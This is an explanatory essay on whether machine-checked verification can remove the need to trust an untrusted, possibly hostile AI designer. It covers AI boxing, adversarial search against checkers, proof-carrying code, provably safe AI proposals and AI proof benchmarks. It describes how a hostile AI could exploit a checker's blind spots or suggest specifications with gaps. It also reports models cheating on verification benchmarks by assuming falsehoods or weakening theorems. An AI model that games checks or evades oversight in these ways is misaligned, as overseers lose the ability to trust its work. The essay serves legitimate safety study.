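# Verified AI designs: whether checking a design can replace trust in its designer

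## The claim that a checked design needs no trusted designer

Verification, in engineering and computer science, means establishing that a design does what it should before anyone relies on it. People usually also rely on their trust in the designer. They ask who designed a bridge and what else that firm has built, because few clients can redo every calculation. Such trust is harder to place in an advanced AI system, which might produce better designs than any person could while nobody can vouch for its aims. If a check were strong enough to be sufficient by itself, it would no longer matter who or what had produced the design.

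Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, stated the idea in March 2022. He wrote that if people had a fast and foolproof way to analyse the blueprints of machines and confirm that the machines were safe, they could trust the design without trusting the designer. He added that "no such method exists".

It is hard to dispute that a fast, foolproof method for checking designs would remove the need to trust the designer. Two identical blueprints, one from a respected engineer and one from a hostile AI, yield machines that behave identically in the same surroundings. A designer's reputation is evidence about the blueprint, and it has value only while something about the blueprint remains in doubt. People can dispute whether such a method is possible, and how fast and foolproof it would have to be.

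### A machine designed inside a box

Bensinger was responding to the common suggestion that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, be kept in a "box" that cuts it off from the outside world. He objected that if the operators want a design for a complex machine, the design has to leave the box, and any information that leaves gives the AI a channel for influencing the world. If the operators let nothing out, they close the channel but get no use from the AI. He made a similar objection about the off switch. A developer who keeps pressing it gets no useful work from the system while the technology spreads to other developers.

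An AI without robot arms or a network connection can still affect the world through people who build from its blueprint. A reliable check on blueprints would remove this difficulty, because the operators could keep the AI isolated, take out the design, and build it only if it passed.

A commenter under the post asked whether Bensinger was demanding too much, perhaps a general method that would rarely reject a good design. The commenter thought a narrower method looked feasible, one that accepted only designs that are simple enough to understand fully or that belong to a well-known category with an established test. The commenter also asked why the method had to be fast, and guessed that anyone who checked slowly would lose their lead to rivals who took more risks.

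Bensinger agreed about speed. He guessed that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) would have between three months and five years before a less cautious project destroyed the world. He quickly became more pessimistic about plans that needed more than about a year. In response to the proposal to reject whatever people cannot verify, he said he knew of no way to save the world using only blueprints that a person could confirm as safe in a reasonable time while a superintelligence tried to manipulate that person. He thought human checking might add a bit of safety or usefulness, but that the main challenge was to make the AI want to help, and that a developer with an adversarial AI had already failed.

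These are short opinions that he offered to start a conversation, and he does not explain how he arrived at the months and years. He and the commenter were also partly discussing different things. The commenter was arguing that, at least for simple designs, there is a check that lets nothing unsafe through. Most of the reply is about whether the designs that pass such a check would be powerful enough to matter, which doesn't contradict the commenter. The remark about having already failed applies most strongly to a developer who knows that the AI is hostile. A check is more useful to a developer who does not know, because it limits the damage if the AI is hostile, and the developer loses only time and some designs if it is not.

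### What it means to check a design

A design, or blueprint, is a description of a program, a neural network or a physical machine that is complete enough for someone to build or run it. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted by a training process.) An untrusted designer is a person or an AI whose competence or intentions the checker does not rely on. Such a designer may be honest or may be trying to get an unsafe design accepted, and the checker treats both cases the same way.

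A specification states, in a formal language, what the design must or must not do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the design meets its specification in every case the model covers.

Traffic lights at a crossroads show the procedure on a small scale. The specification requires that the north–south light and the east–west light are never green together. In the design, both lights start at red and follow two rules: only one light changes at a time, and a light may leave red only while the other is red. Suppose at least one light is red before a change. If the changing light leaves red, the second rule guarantees that the other is red. If the changing light was amber or green, the other must already be the red one. In both cases the first rule keeps the other light red during the change, so at least one light is still red afterwards. Since both lights start at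 red, this holds after every change, and the two lights are never green together.

The proof covers every sequence, including those that a tester watching the crossroads for a year would not see. No step in the proof depends on who wrote the controller.

The check also covers only the specification and the model. A controller that keeps both lights red permanently satisfies the same requirement, and a wiring fault that shows green when the controller commands red is outside the model. Harvard Edge's *Week 13* (2024), a Harvard course post on verifying designs that people no longer fully understand, cites a more serious example from computer chips: the Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities, which affected billions of processors. The hardware worked exactly as its designers intended, but the flaw was in the design's use of speculative execution, a technique in which a processor starts on instructions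 before it has determined whether they are needed.

Most everyday checking involves no proof. In an inspection, a person judges a design by reading, testing or questioning it, as in code review at a software company.

A checker can falsely accept an unsafe design or falsely reject a safe one. It could avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every design, or all false rejections by accepting every design. The commenter who asked whether Bensinger expected a "low false negative rate" seems from context to have meant few false rejections. The proposal was to tolerate a great many false rejections in exchange for very few false acceptances, which leaves open the large question of how much anyone could still build.

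### Why a hostile designer changes the standard

A little probability shows what "foolproof" has to mean. Let *u* be the chance, before any check, that a blueprint from a given designer is unsafe. Let *a* be the share of unsafe designs that the checker passes, and *r* the share of safe designs that it rejects. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted design is unsafe is

*ua* / (*ua* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)).

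If *a* is zero, the result is zero for every value of *u*, provided that the designer submits something that passes. The designer's character then has no effect on the result, which is the exact form of the claim about trust. For any other value of *a*, it does have an effect. Suppose a checker passes one unsafe design in a thousand and never rejects a safe one. If 1% of a designer's designs are unsafe, an accepted design from that designer has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being unsafe. If 99% are unsafe, the chance is 9%. The risk differs by a factor of roughly nine thousand, even though the checker and its verdict are the same.

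Even this makes the checker look better than it is, because it treats *a* as a fixed number. Someone has to estimate *a* from a sample of designs, and while an honest designer's mistakes fall without regard to the checker's weak points, a hostile designer can choose to put flaws there. The Pentium division bug of 1994, which Harvard Edge also describes, illustrates the difference. The chip occasionally returned a wrong answer when it divided, and because a fault in silicon can't be patched, the bug cost Intel $475 million. A user whose numbers arrive by chance would rarely see the error, but anyone who knows which numbers trigger it can produce it at will.

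Now suppose that one unsafe design in a million passes, which would be an excellent record for most kinds of inspection. A designer who can try a billion unsafe designs should expect

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

of them to pass, and can pick whichever of the thousand is most useful to it. One would be enough. If the tries are independent, a million of them already give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three million give 95%. To bring the expected number of successes down to one in a hundred against a billion tries, the checker could pass no more than one unsafe design in a hundred billion, and a designer with more computing power would wear away that margin too.

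The calculation assumes that the designer can find out privately which designs pass, which a checker may be able to prevent. A designer with its own copy of the checker can run the search unseen. One that must submit every attempt openly would have about a million failures for each success, and if the checker accepted nothing more from it after catching the first unsafe submission, its chance of getting an unsafe design through would stay near one in a million. Keeping the method secret and capping submissions therefore help, but they help less against a designer that can predict the verdicts by reasoning about how the checker works, because it can look for the blind spot directly instead of searching at random.

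Computer scientists express this as the difference between an average-case and a worst-case guarantee. An average-case guarantee limits the chance that an unsafe design passes when designs come from a stated source, such as the past work of a company's engineers. A worst-case guarantee means that every design the checker accepts is safe, whatever its source, so a designer cannot weaken the guarantee by choosing what to submit. It does not limit false rejections, so a checker can meet it even if it is slow, handles only a narrow range of designs, and rejects many safe ones.

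Cryptographers already work to a standard of this kind. They ask whether any attack, however intelligent the attacker, would do much better than trying every key, rather than what share of attackers a cipher defeats. They then choose keys long enough to make trying every key infeasible. Nobody has proved that the widely used cipher AES meets this standard, though it has been well tested. A cipher also has a far simpler job than a complex machine, and its designers can state in a few lines what an attacker must not achieve.

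The question has become practical because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company's own figures, which show that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes another self-reported measure, by which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Here, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

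The figures available for the checks on this work describe average cases. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge, and the company found in a retrospective analysis that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful, but engineers presumably introduced those bugs by accident, so the fraction doesn't measure how well the reviewer would catch code written to get past it. Anthropic also runs a monitor that screens its AI agents' actions before they take effect. Raj reports that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That figure covers only what the monitor stopped, and judging false acceptance would require the number of harmful actions it let through, if any. The billion decisions do show that the number of tries in the calculation above is plausible, though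 an agent's decision is much smaller than a complete design.

People see only a small part of this activity. A second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Having another AI read the code eases the shortage of reviewers, but that AI's reliability must also be established. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

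A check that met the worst-case standard would depend on several parts, each of which can fail while the others hold. A machine-checked proof has to show that the design meets its specification, and the specification has to rule out the harms that people care about. The world model, a formal description of the surroundings the design will act in, has to be accurate wherever the proof relies on it. The proof checker, which tests each step of the proof, has to work correctly, as do the compiler that translates the design into a form a machine can run and the hardware that runs them. Finally, a human reviewer has to read the specification, inspect whatever the proof leaves out and decide whether to build the design, possibly while the designer is trying to influence that decision.

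## How a machine-checked proof can replace trust in its author

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact language. Each line must either be an axiom, which is accepted without proof, or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One such rule, modus ponens, allows the line *Q* to follow from the lines *P* and "if *P* then *Q*". A program that tests a use of this rule only compares symbols. It checks that both lines appear earlier in the proof and rejects the proof if either is missing. The result does not depend on what *P* and *Q* are about or who wrote them.

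A proof checker rejects every attempted proof of a false statement, as long as the axioms and rules are sound and the checker, which can have bugs, applies them correctly. A hostile designer who would get past an inspector after a billion tries would therefore still fail to get a false statement past such a checker.

### Searching for a proof and checking one

Finding a proof is much harder than checking it. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. A language with 50 symbols has about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 symbols, which is far too many to go through one by one, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Once somebody has a candidate proof of that length, the checker only has to read its 1,000 symbols.

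*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a proposal for controlling advanced AI, gives the example of Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in which each step of a proof substitutes expressions into an axiom or an earlier theorem. Its checker is 300 lines of Python code, which a programmer could read in an afternoon, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Omohundro has also described a checker of similar length, 350 lines, that checks all of Metamath's 40,000 theorems in a few seconds.

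The searcher may use any method, including guesswork. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof into parts makes the search much easier. With two symbols there are 2^100 strings of length 100, about 10^30. If the searcher can guess a halfway statement and look for two proofs of length 50, the number of candidates falls to 2^50 + 2^50, about 2 × 10^15. A language model can supply the guess even if it is unreliable. If 99 of its 100 suggested proofs are wrong, the checker discards them, and the remaining one establishes its theorem as firmly as a famous mathematician's proof would.

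### Code that arrives with a proof

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, used this difference to protect an operating system. Applications may benefit from adding their own code to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the machine, but a faulty or malicious addition could overwrite anything in memory. A digital signature would show who sent the code but not what it does, so Necula and Lee required a proof instead.

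They called the result proof-carrying code, a program delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. The code consumer, here the kernel, first publishes the specification, which might list the parts of memory that a program may read or write. The code producer writes a program, translates it into machine code, proves that the machine code meets the specification, and sends the code and proof together. The consumer works out from the code which statement must be true for the specification to hold, then checks whether the proof establishes that statement. If it does, the consumer runs the code at full speed, and otherwise it rejects the code.

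The producer does the hard work of finding a proof, and the consumer only has to check it, which is much easier. The consumer doesn't need a list of approved suppliers or an outside authority. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Lee, 1996), which describes this method, reports that it beat earlier approaches in safety and performance on network packet filters, which are small programs that decide what incoming data to keep.

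### A controller and a tampered copy

A small example shows the whole exchange. A factory wants software to control a heater. The software receives a number *x* from 0 to 100 and sends the heater a power level, and the heater is dangerous above 80. The factory publishes this specification:

for every *x* from 0 to 100, the output is at most 80.

An untrusted designer sends a program that outputs min(80, 2*x*), the smaller of 80 and 2*x*. Written out, it has two branches:

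- if 2*x* ≤ 80, output 2*x*;
- otherwise, output 80.

The factory's own software reads the program and places the specification at the end of each branch. This gives the statement that the designer has to prove for every *x* in the range:

(if 2*x* ≤ 80, then 2*x* ≤ 80) and (if 2*x* > 80, then 80 ≤ 80).

The designer's proof has four steps.

1. Take any *x* from 0 to 100.
2. Suppose 2*x* ≤ 80. The output is 2*x*, and the supposition already states that 2*x* ≤ 80.
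3. Suppose 2*x* > 80. The output is 80, and 80 ≤ 80 because every number is at most itself.
4. Either 2*x* ≤ 80 or 2*x* > 80, so the output is at most 80 in every case.

The checker finds a rule for each step and accepts the program. If *x* must be a whole number, the factory could have tried all 101 inputs instead. It could not try all 1.8 × 10^19 values of a 64-bit input, but the proof would not be any longer.

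Now suppose that somebody alters the first branch:

- if 2*x* ≤ 80 or *x* = 73, output 2*x*;
- otherwise, output 80.

The copy behaves like the original except at 73, where it outputs 146. A tester who tries ten different whole numbers at random has a 90% chance of missing this, but the checker catches it at once. The factory's software derives a new statement from the altered code, and its first half now reads "if 2*x* ≤ 80 or *x* = 73, then 2*x* ≤ 80". Step 2 of the old proof no longer works, because the supposition allows *x* = 73 and 2*x* ≤ 80 does not follow from that. The designer cannot repair the proof, because the statement is false. At 73 it would require 146 ≤ 80.

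If the designer altered the program but attached a valid proof about the original, the factory would reject it, because the factory derives the statement to be proved from the code it will run. It would also reject a proof that the output never exceeds 150, because it compares the proved result with its own copy of the specification. A change that lowers the cap to 70 would pass, given a new proof with 70 ≤ 80 in step 3, and the heater would still be safe. So tampering leads either to a rejection or to a program that still meets the specification.

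### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this arrangement from packet filters to advanced AI and the machines it might use to do harm. They divide producing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. People would write the specification, with AI helping them notice what they had left out, and AI would do the other three tasks. It would write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

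They expect most of the code that finally runs to be ordinary software, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would do the learning, and AI tools would then turn what the networks had learned into code.

Hardware would enforce the rule. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine chips that will not run any program without a valid proof, and devices that check each action against a formal rule before carrying it out. Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Under the scheme, the AI would not produce a virus design without a proof that it was harmless, the data centre's chips would not run uncertified AI programs, the DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories would get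 this protection first, followed by the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

Omohundro insists that none of this depends on a trustworthy AI. In reply to a summary that suggested otherwise, he said that anyone, trusted or not, can create a proof, and that others can check it without trusting its creator. He would welcome trustworthy AI, but thinks it is a mistake to rely on it while many groups build open models with different intentions and others work to strip the safety features from commercial ones. Another participant accepted this for proofs, but expected to need AI to produce the right specifications. This is a fair objection to the part of the plan in which AI helps people write the specification. No checker tests that advice, so an untrustworthy AI could deliberately recommend a specification with a gap. A later framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, which both men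 helped to write, gives more space to specifications and to models of the world.

The hardware part requires much more than the proof part, because a proof protects only machines that refuse to run code without one. The factory in the example can protect its heater by installing a checker, whatever anyone else does. But to stop a terrorist group from running a dangerous AI, every supplier of sufficiently powerful chips would have to build in this refusal, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard that suppliers must follow. They compare it to the approval a drug needs before a company can sell it. They also acknowledge that some components of the plan do not exist yet.

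Their claim that this is the only path to controllable AI rests partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must be one that something can violate, and that a powerful hostile AI may well find out how. This follows only if no proof exists. A property can hold in every case while its shortest proof is too long for anyone to find, so engineers may lack a proof even though no attack is possible. The argument does support the weaker claim that people without a proof cannot be sure whether the property can be violated.

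### What AI can now prove about programs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro described writing the code and proving it correct as the two hard tasks. People had verified a small operating system kernel, seL4, but only with what the two researchers called "gargantuan effort". Their plan needed AI to do such work quickly and on a large scale, which it could not do at the time.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) measured how far AI had come two years later. "Vericoding" means giving a model a formal specification and asking for both a program and a proof. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages: Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean generally needs whoever writes the proof to guide it. For most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts and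 saw the error messages after each failure. The results below leave out about 4,000 Lean tasks that the team reported separately because their specifications were weaker.

| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

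The tasks were not identical across the languages, but *AlgoVeri* (2026) used matching specifications in all three and also found Dafny the easiest for AI. Dafny is easier than Verus partly because it follows the machine less closely. In the heater example, 2*x* can reach 200, but a signed eight-bit number can hold at most 127. A Verus user must prove that the result fits, whereas Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit.

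Scores in Lean rose quickly during the following year. On VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks, the best single model in Bursuc and colleagues' test had solved 15.3%. In March, *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the rate from 15% to 55% at small computing budgets by combining automatic solvers with an AI agent. In August, *P³* (2026) reported 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 with ordinary Lean tools and 74.6% when the agent planned the program and the proof together. These tests differ in the number of attempts, the tools and sometimes the style of program, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a rise this large.

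By October some tests had become too easy. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) ran several agents on 100 proof tasks from real software projects. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 at a high effort setting without special tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score at low effort rose from 93 to 100 when it worked inside Lwin's framework. Lwin, who works at a start-up and was testing his own system, also reports that Opus 5 proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate mathematics competition, at an average cost of $4.72. In August 2025 the leading system had solved a little over half of them. Opus 5 may have seen solutions to some of these old problems in training, so the score is a weaker guide to its ability. The proofs are still valid, because a checker applies the same test to remembered and original proofs.

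Whole programs remain harder than single tasks. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects, each divided into several modules, and 90 minutes to write the code and prove every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. Ten projects were never completed by any agent in any version of the test. *Vero* counts complete projects because the code may violate any specification left unproved. The agents could usually prove local facts but had more trouble finding properties that hold across a whole project and building a shared library of intermediate results. Almost all the completed projects had such a library.

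With more time and human guidance, AI has gone well beyond these limits. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, with the help of Claude Code agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, runs on several processor cores at once, and was not designed for verification. The proof took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. It is about 1.6 million lines long, or some 240 lines for each line of kernel code. The work found 11 bugs in xv6.

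Reading that proof at 10,000 lines a day would take more than five months. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read it, because Rocq, a proof checker, had verified it. They worked instead on the overall plan, the intermediate specifications and the final theorem, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Under one version of the theorem, if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will print anything, or that one program cannot read another's secrets. Within those limits, people can rely on the result without having to judge Claude's competence or intentions.

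### Keeping the proof tied to the right statement

In the heater example, the factory kept its own copy of the specification and derived the statement to be proved from the code. Benchmark designers have had to add the same protection, because AI models sometimes try to change the problem they were given. Bursuc and colleagues screened for models that told the checker to assume a falsehood, from which anything can be proved, or that replaced a requirement with "true". Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete, Ye and colleagues' grader rejected 14% as cheating.

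An author can weaken a theorem without changing its wording. Lwin gives the example of a theorem that some number is the greatest in a set, which becomes much easier to prove if the author redefines "greatest" to mean only "belongs to the set". Lwin's framework therefore compares the theorem's statement with the original, looks for redefined names and lists the axioms behind each proof. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the target statement is unchanged and the proof depends on no new axioms.

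The choice of axioms can noticeably change the score. Six of Lwin's configurations solved all 100 software tasks under the benchmark's rules. When he allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, their scores fell to between 88 and 96. Some projects already contained gaps or extra assumptions, and a proof that builds on them inherits them even if the agent did nothing wrong.

A high success rate can mean very little if nobody has fixed a specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and the Dafny verifier checks it. With Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement about what the output should be, so the verifier had only checked things such as whether the program would finish. Only 1.9% had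 a requirement tied to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues note that this last test is rough, because a requirement written directly into the program can be meaningful and still fail it.

They also tested their own system, in which every program had to refer to a specification that another AI agent had written. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, depending on the problem set. On a set of 687 problems where AI must write the specification, the code and the proof, their system succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. The best previously published rate was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 1.9% in a single attempt per problem, compared with roughly 70% on VERINA, which supplies the specification. The problems, languages and numbers of attempts all differ, so the missing specification explains only part of that gap. Even so, the results support Tegmark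 and Omohundro's decision to leave the specification to people.

### Mathematics with and without a checked proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which allow a large comparison between AI proofs that a machine has checked and AI proofs that readers have to trust or examine themselves. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a machine-checked version in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

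Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the true share with faults is probably higher, since few mathematicians had had time to read the rest.

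Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but Infobae reports that he is worried about the majority that have no Lean proof. A reader who cannot follow the argument for one of these must rely on the model's record, and a proof checker removes the need for that kind of trust. If a result has a complete Lean proof, the model's other mistakes don't affect it. The reader still has to understand the theorem and its definitions, but Lean checks the steps.

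Lean checks only the proof written in Lean. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem but that the paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, in which case the Lean check does not support the one in the paper.

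A similar dispute followed over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, and a committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objects that the theorem establishes existence only in a weak sense, which the official description of the prize problem expressly excludes. The post does not dispute that the proof passes Lean's check. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that the committee's assessments of this part of the work mainly check whether the Lean statements match the claims made in words.

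## Why no method can check every design, and what checking costs

The factory in the heater example makes the designer supply a proof. No program can take any design, with or without a proof, and always return the right verdict, however fast the computer. Such a program would be more convenient, but it would also solve a problem that Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in the 1930s.

### Rice's theorem

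Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. He proved that if a property concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Never sends the heater more than 80" is such a property.

To prove the result for safety, suppose there were a perfect checker, which always finished and returned "safe" for exactly the programs that never send the heater more than 80. For any program *Q* and input *x*, we can write a new program *W* with two steps.

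1. Run *Q* on *x*, with *Q*'s own outputs disconnected from the heater.
2. If *Q* finishes, send the heater 146.

*W* is unsafe if *Q* finishes, and safe if *Q* runs forever, because then *W* never reaches step 2. You could therefore find out whether *Q* finishes by building *W* and running the checker on it. This would work for every *Q* and *x*, so the perfect safety checker would also be able to determine whether any program halts.

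Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If a program *H* could do this, we could write a program *D* that takes the text of a program *P* and uses *H* to check whether *P* halts when given its own text as input. *D* loops forever if *H* returns "halts" and stops if *H* returns "does not halt". When *D* runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* returns, so *H* is wrong. Therefore neither *H* nor the perfect safety checker can exist.

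Rice's theorem still allows imperfect checkers. A checker that takes all programs must sometimes give a wrong verdict or none, but the factory's proof checker errs only by rejecting safe programs. It therefore meets the worst-case standard, which the theorem rules out only for checkers that never reject a safe program.

### Programs written to be verified

People often raise the halting problem as an objection to verified AI. Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design systems from the start so that their safety can be proved.

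Suppose a plant has 300 valves along a pipe, and an accident happens if two neighbouring valves are open at once. One controller starts with every valve closed, moves one valve at a time, and opens a valve only when its neighbours are closed. Neither closing a valve nor opening one whose neighbours are closed can create a pair of open neighbours, so no such pair ever occurs. A fact like this, which is true at the start and stays true after every step, is called an invariant. The proof would be the same length for a million valves.

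A rival controller chooses each move with a complicated formula that a training process fitted to the positions of all 300 valves. It might be equally safe, but nothing in the formula shows why, and a proof might require checking every combination of valve positions one by one. Under Omohundro's rule, the plant would reject it. The designer could then add a small program that blocks any move that would open a valve next to an open one. The proof would need to cover only that program, and the formula could stay obscure.

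Some programming languages enforce part of this discipline. If the number of repetitions must be fixed before each loop starts, every program halts. The restriction also excludes useful programs that would have halted anyway. For example, an interpreter for such a language cannot be written in the language itself. Dafny, one of the languages in the AI benchmarks, allows more kinds of loop, but the programmer has to help with the harder proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro list the hints it needs, including loop invariants and reasons why loops end.

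The makers of seL4, the small operating system kernel verified by hand, made about 500 changes to its specification and prototype during the first stage of the proof, half to fix bugs and half to make the proof easier. The kernel lost some speed. By 2014 the verified version needed 227 processor cycles to pass a short message, against 188 for the team's best unverified version. It also responded to interrupts about ten times more slowly than seemed achievable, because letting interrupts break into more operations would have added many invariants to prove. These losses are tolerable for many uses, and smaller than in the 1970s, when a team at UCLA made its whole kernel about ten times slower so that they could verify it.

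Requiring proof also means giving up designs that work without anybody knowing why, which is the larger sacrifice. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers always have an argument for why their code is correct, and they expect AI to turn such arguments into formal proofs. This is plausible for most human engineering, but a training process or a long automated search can produce a design with no such argument behind it. The neural networks in today's AI systems are examples. Omohundro also accepts that older systems, which weren't built to be verified, will stay vulnerable until they are replaced, and he thinks this period may involve great hardship and loss of life.

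### When a safety property has no proof

Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that something can violate any safety property that has no proof. If that is true, the designs that a strict checker rejects because they lack a proof were unsafe anyway, and rejecting them would look like a much smaller sacrifice. Whether it is true depends on what kind of program they mean and how long a proof may be.

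When programs can use unlimited memory, every sound proof system, meaning one that proves only true statements, leaves some safe programs without a proof of safety. Suppose the program *W* is safe exactly when another program, *Q*, never finishes. If a sound proof system contained a proof of safety for every safe *W*, anyone could settle whether *Q* finishes by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Either *Q* would finish or the search would find a proof that *W* is safe. Turing proved that no method can settle this question for every program, so no such proof system exists.

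Gödel's theorem allows for this. It covers statements that are true in every mathematical structure that fits the axioms, and axioms about whole numbers also fit some structures with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. If *W*'s safety has no proof, then in one of these structures *Q* "finishes" after one of the extra numbers of steps. No real machine will run for that many steps, so an attacker cannot use the violation.

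Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this difficulty by assuming finitely many states. If a machine has a fixed memory, one can in principle list every state it can reach. If none is dangerous, the list is a proof of safety. If one is, the steps leading to it are an attack. So every safety property of a finite model has either a proof or a violation, as they claim.

Even a short program can be safe without having a safety proof of practical length. For example, a heater program could search every proof shorter than a million symbols for one showing that the program itself is safe. If it finds one, it sends the heater an unsafe setting, 146. Otherwise, it turns the heater off. If the proof rules are sound, the search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program do what the proof had ruled out. So the program is safe, but any proof of this under those rules has at least a million symbols.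 Changing "million" to "trillion" raises that minimum to a trillion symbols and adds almost nothing to the program. This example is contrived, but most computer scientists expect that some more ordinary finite systems also have only impractically long proofs, although nobody has proved this.

The argument also applies to a model of the machine, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the factory fits a fuse that keeps the heater below 80 whatever the software commands. In a model that leaves out the fuse, faulty software can overheat the heater, although the real heater is safe. An unsafe machine can also be safe in the model. For example, a wiring fault could make the traffic lights unsafe despite a valid proof.

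### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Anyone who assumes that the proof rules are sound can see in a few lines that the heater program is safe, even though the rules themselves allow no short proof. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar gap to prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at the same time. Their definitions are unusual:

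- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may output "don't know" as often as necessary.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Let *A* be a system that judges whether programs always terminate. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs *A* on the program's own text. If *A* outputs "terminates", the program loops for ever, and otherwise it stops. If *A* is safe, it cannot output "terminates", because the output would then be false, so the program stops. This reasoning gives people who trust *A* a short proof that the program terminates. *A* can never give that answer, so it is not an AGI.

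This simple version assumes that *A* always finishes and does not act at random, but the full proof drops both assumptions. Another version covers finite computations. For any time limit *T*, there is a program that people who trust *A* can prove will not halt within *T* steps, using a proof of fixed length, but *A* must run for nearly *T* steps before it can output anything except "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities, even if those may be off by as much as 0.25.

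The theorem is correct for these definitions, but they make the result sound much more alarming than it is. "Safe" here means never making a false statement, so an AI that designed a deadly virus without making one would count as safe, while a harmless chatbot that once got a sum wrong would not. A single unsolved problem also disqualifies a system as AGI, even if somebody built the problem around that system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions may be enough in practice.

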